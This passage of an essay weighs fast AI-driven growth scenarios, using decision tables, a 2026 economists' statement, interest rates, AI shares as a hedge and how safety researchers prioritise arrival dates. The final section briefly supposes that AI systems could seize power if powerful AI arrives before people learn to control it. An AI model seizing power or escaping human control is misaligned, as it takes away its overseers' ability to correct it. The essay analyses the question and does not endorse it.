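The weight of the fast-growth scenario also depends on which options we compare. The next table keeps the scenario's probability at 5 percent. The last row compares two ways of preparing, one of which uses equipment the owner can sell for 0.5 if the boom never comes.

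| Choice | Difference if growth is fast | Difference if growth is ordinary | Fast growth's share of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare instead of doing nothing | +30 | −1 | 61 percent |
| Commit instead of preparing | +70 | −19 | 16 percent |
| Prepare with resaleable equipment | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

The same forecast gets a weight of twelve times its probability in the first choice, about three times in the second and zero in the third. So a planner has to work out how much weight fast growth deserves separately for each decision.

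### The economists' statement

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement calling for preparation. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios, and they ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

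The signatories write that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such a change and to build incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. IBTimes UK's *AI May Give Us Only a Few Years* notes that they don't ask anyone to slow AI down.

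The statement contains no probability, growth rate or budget, so people with very different forecasts can sign it, and the number of signatures is weak evidence of how likely a boom is. Daron Acemoglu signed, although his published estimate of AI's contribution to growth is among the lowest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also signed, and separately told the Associated Press (2026) that a drastic transformation is "highly plausible". UVA Darden (2026), Korinek's business school, describes the statement as one contribution to an unsettled debate.

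Whether the case for acting relies on small probabilities depends on what the preparations are for. If they are for job losses, the relevant event is the arrival of highly capable AI, and the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance on average. That is an ordinary risk, and the losses could come even if total output grew by only 3 or 4 percent a year. If the preparations make sense only when output grows by more than 10 percent a year, the same economists put the probability at around 1 percent for the late 2040s, so the measures would have to be very cheap or very effective to be worthwhile.

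Research costs little and its results would be useful in a slow transition too, so it easily passes the 3 percent test in the table and might pass at any probability. The request for "institutions" is much vaguer. It could mean something like cheap preparation, such as a law that extends unemployment benefits when many jobs disappear at once, or something like a heavy commitment, such as a permanent basic income that costs a large share of national output. Nothing in the four sentences supports the basic income over the benefits law.

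### Waiting, learning and reversible steps

The main argument for acting quickly is Korinek's warning in the release that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". He argued that societies had decades to adapt to earlier technologies but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. He is right that governments shouldn't wait for certainty, but they can also take a small step now and keep the option of a larger one.

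Option value is the value of being able to choose later, with better information. Suppose a government would gain 100 by committing now, but only 40 by waiting until growth has visibly sped up. Suppose also that if it prepared before waiting, it could expand faster when it did commit, and would gain 80.

| Plan | If growth is ordinary | If growth is fast | Expected value at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
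| Commit now | −20 | +100 | −8 |
| Prepare now and stop there | −1 | +30 | +2.1 |
| Do nothing now, commit if growth speeds up | 0 | +40 | +4 |
| Prepare now, commit if growth speeds up | −1 | +80 | +7.1 |

The last plan is best of the four at probabilities between about 2 and 49 percent. Before we allowed for a second stage, committing at once was best from 21 percent upwards. The chance to expand later therefore more than doubles the probability needed to justify an irreversible commitment.

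This depends on how much a government loses by waiting. If acting late gained only 35 for a government that had prepared and 30 for one that hadn't, committing at once would be best at probabilities above 23 percent, close to the original threshold of 21 percent. Korinek's claim that there may be only a few years implies that the gains from acting late are low. Those gains will be low for measures that take a decade to build, such as a new kind of school system, and high for a cash payment that the tax office could start sending within months.

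We can calculate the value of information in the same way. If fast growth has a 10 percent probability, someone who knew in advance which scenario would happen could commit if growth was going to be fast and do nothing otherwise. This strategy has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 = 10, compared with 2.1 for simply preparing, so perfect foreknowledge is worth up to 7.9. That is a lot to spend on research for a project that costs only 1.

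Real warnings are imperfect. Suppose some economic indicator gives a warning 80 percent of the time when fast growth is coming and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. After a warning, the probability of fast growth rises from 10 to 47 percent, and committing is best. Without one it falls to 2.4 percent, and doing nothing is best. Following the indicator has an expected value of

0.08 × 100 − 0.09 × 20 = 6.2

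so it is worth about 4.1 more than preparing without it. This assumes that the warning comes early enough to get the full 100. A weaker indicator, which could only move the probability to 5 or 15 percent, would be worth nothing here, because preparing would still be the best option after either result. More forecasting helps only if it might change what people do.

Reversible steps are better than irreversible ones for the same reason. A law with an expiry date, a pilot scheme or a rented building limits the loss if growth stays ordinary. This also applies to adopting AI. In a model by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, a new technology might cause a disaster, and the best policy is to adopt it gradually if adoption can't be undone. But waiting can also be hard to reverse, because a government that lets a few companies gain control of an industry may struggle to get that control back.

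### What interest rates can tell a saver

A household deciding how much to save might look to financial markets for a forecast. The most relevant price is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate on savings minus inflation. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that this rate should be high if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction.

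People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have none. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract money. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule,

*r* = ρ + γ*g*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption and γ again measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls. The remaining term, ρ, is the rate at which people discount the future for its own sake, and it rises with the chance of extinction. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1 percent, growth of 1 percent a year implies a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent.

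Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using surveys of professional forecasters and inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. When forecasters expected ten-year growth to be 1 percentage point higher, the real rate on these bonds was about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample covering up to 89 countries, where they had to estimate real rates by subtracting expected inflation from ordinary bond rates, the difference was only 0.19 points. Both results fit the direction the theory predicts, but expected growth explained about 1 percent of the variation in the larger sample, so most of the movement in interest rates comes from other factors.

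In a forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in that time or markets are badly underestimating it. In March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations still weren't showing up in interest rates.

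But low rates are much better evidence against a confident forecast of high growth than against a small probability of it. In the earlier 30-year example, incomes grow by either 2 or 20 percent a year. With γ = 1 and no impatience, the real rate on a 30-year bond would be as follows.

| Probability of the boom | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 percent |
| 1 percent | 2.03 percent |
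| 5 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 20 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 4.4 percent |
| 100 percent | 20 percent |

A bond pays a fixed sum, which is worth almost nothing to people 237 times as rich. A 5 percent chance of a boom can therefore lower the bond's value by at most about 5 percent, which over 30 years adds 0.17 percentage points a year to its interest rate. A 5 percent chance of extinction in that time would have the same effect. Interest rates move by this much for many other reasons, so a saver can't use them to tell whether investors put the chance of a boom at 1 or 5 percent.

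Investors may also have little reason to correct a rate that is too low. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to the forum post, argues that a bet on early transformation ties up money until the winner is either dead or too rich to need it. An investor who expected this would do better to spend more now, but one person's spending doesn't move a national interest rate.

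The most direct evidence on how bond markets respond to AI points the opposite way from the simple prediction that interest rates will rise. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading AI companies released major models. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

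In the standard model with γ = 2, this would mean that an average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Both readings seem odd for good news about AI. Thirty dates is also a small sample, though Andrews and Farboodi found that the pattern was not due to any one, two or three releases.

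One explanation Andrews and Farboodi consider is that the people who buy safe bonds don't expect to share in the gains. Households also differ in this way in Maresca's model, summarized in an abstract in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In that model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the interest rate on safe savings falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi also mention that wealthy people might save much of what they gain from AI, or that a boom might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, but they can't tell which explanation is right.

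### What households should do about it

The first of these explanations is also the most useful for deciding how much to save. Compare someone whose income follows the average with the worker from the earlier example, whose income would be half of today's level in a boom. At γ = 2, a 5 percent chance of the boom changes the value of one dollar in year 30 like this:

- For the person who shares in the boom, the dollar is worth 5 percent less than it would be if the boom were impossible.
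- For the worker who is left out, it is worth 61 percent more.

The first person should save very slightly less, while the second has good reason to save more. Nearly everyone would be making a mistake if they spent their retirement savings because they expect a boom. They would give up a great deal in the likely case that no boom comes, and the result would be disastrous for anyone who turns out to be the second person. Betting against long-term bonds is risky too. A rise in the 30-year real rate from 2 to 3 percent would cut such a bond's price by about a quarter, but someone who sold before the model releases Andrews and Farboodi studied would, on average, have missed a gain.

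A worker who fears being left out would ideally own something that pays more in a boom. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models AI shares as this kind of hedge. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper from his outline, and he reports that one of its propositions is wrong as written. But his price formula is easy to check by hand.

Each year, the model economy has a small chance of a jump that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share, so the household ends up 25 percent poorer. With γ = 4, a dollar is then worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much to the household. AI companies' dividends also rise 3.2-fold, so they become about ten times as valuable to the household. A jump with a 1 percent chance therefore accounts for about 9 percent of the value of next year's dividend.

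Buyers will pay for that protection. The table gives the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of the jump | Chance that a jump means extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 percent | 0 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1 percent | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1 percent | 20 percent | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1 percent chance of this scenario doubles the price of AI shares relative to other shares. The scenario clearly deserves extra weight despite being unlikely, because the household would become poorer if it happened. The possibility of extinction lowers the price, since nobody would be left to collect the dividends.

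The table also suggests caution, because if investors have already bid up AI shares as a hedge, a new buyer gets less protection for each dollar and loses more if the boom turns out to be a bubble. The shares might not pay out even in a real boom. Chow and colleagues note that the decisive company might not be publicly listed, that a government might seize its profits, and that higher interest rates would reduce what future profits are worth today. Chen similarly notes that ordinary households can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. A small holding in a broad fund that includes AI companies is a sensible hedge for many workers, but borrowing to buy more would be speculation.

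Governments can provide some of the protection that markets can't. In a more extreme version of Chen's model, total consumption rises tenfold but the typical household's falls by half. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners' consumption, paid out to households, would raise the typical household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if 27 percent of the money were wasted. Chen suggests designing such transfers in advance and letting a boom trigger them. Such a law would cost very little in an ordinary future, so it is worthwhile even if a boom is unlikely. But the people who owned most of the new wealth would have the means and motive to get it repealed.

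### Working on the early scenarios

Some people who want to make AI safer focus on scenarios in which very powerful AI arrives within a few years, even if they think a later date is more likely. They reason that their work would matter more if it arrived soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, separates this argument into the probability of each arrival date and leverage, meaning how much a given strategy would achieve if that date were right.

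The main argument for focusing on early scenarios is that less work will have been done on the problem before powerful AI arrives. Suppose 1,000 people work on it now and their number grows by 20 percent a year. They will have done about 7,400 person-years of work if powerful AI arrives in five years, and about 187,000 if it arrives in twenty. If every doubling of the total helps equally, an extra person-year of work now matters 25 times as much in the early scenario, and concentrating on that scenario is worthwhile if its probability is above about 4 percent. Supporters add that AI systems would be more likely to seize power in an early scenario, because people would have had less time to learn how to control them.

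Less time also means that fewer projects can be finished. Training new researchers or building an organisation may take longer than five years. If a project has only a one in ten chance of finishing in time, its advantage drops from 25 to 2.5, and the break-even probability rises to 29 percent. The early scenario could also be so dangerous that nothing done now would help much. On the logistic (S-shaped) curve often used to model chances of success, the same small improvement adds about 13 times as many percentage points to a 50 percent chance as to a 2 percent chance.

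The early scenario may not stay neglected either, because governments and companies would presumably rush to help once the danger became obvious. If they added 50,000 person-years of work shortly before the arrival, whenever it came, the advantage of the early scenario would fall from 25 to about 4. It would fall further if most people working on AI safety today already focused on early arrival.

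The decision also depends on what happens to the work if the change comes late. Suppose the advantage is 4 and the alternative to urgent work is patient work that is worth 1 in the late scenario and nothing in the early one.

| Value of the urgent work if the change comes late | Probability of early change needed |
|---|---|
| +0.5 | 11 percent |
| 0 | 20 percent |
| −0.5 | 27 percent |

Urgent work could have negative value if people spent their savings, exhausted themselves or lost the public's trust by warning of something that didn't happen on time. A commenter on the forum post *Broad timelines* expects the first row to be typical, because most work done for early scenarios remains useful later, while patient work often comes too late for the early ones. This seems plausible for technical research on today's AI systems, but much less so for a student who leaves university to campaign,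 since the lost education would matter more the longer the wait.

In the forum version of their note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, MacAskill and Taylor also argue that people have neglected how good the future would be in each scenario. Accounting for this could reverse the ranking. If a slower transition would give people time to plan for a better future, preventing a disaster in that scenario would preserve a more valuable future. MacAskill and Taylor describe the note as rough and say they are less confident in its conclusions than usual.

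Different people can still prepare for different arrival dates. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, thinks the arrival date of transformative AI is so uncertain that people should spread their efforts across the whole range of possible dates, including slow work that builds on itself over many years. As more people work on one scenario, each additional person achieves less, so a community that gives early arrival a 20 percent chance should still put some people on it and many on later dates. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that people who agree on the probabilities should still specialise according to what they can do. For example, an official who already advises ministers is much more likely than a first-year student to achieve something within two years.
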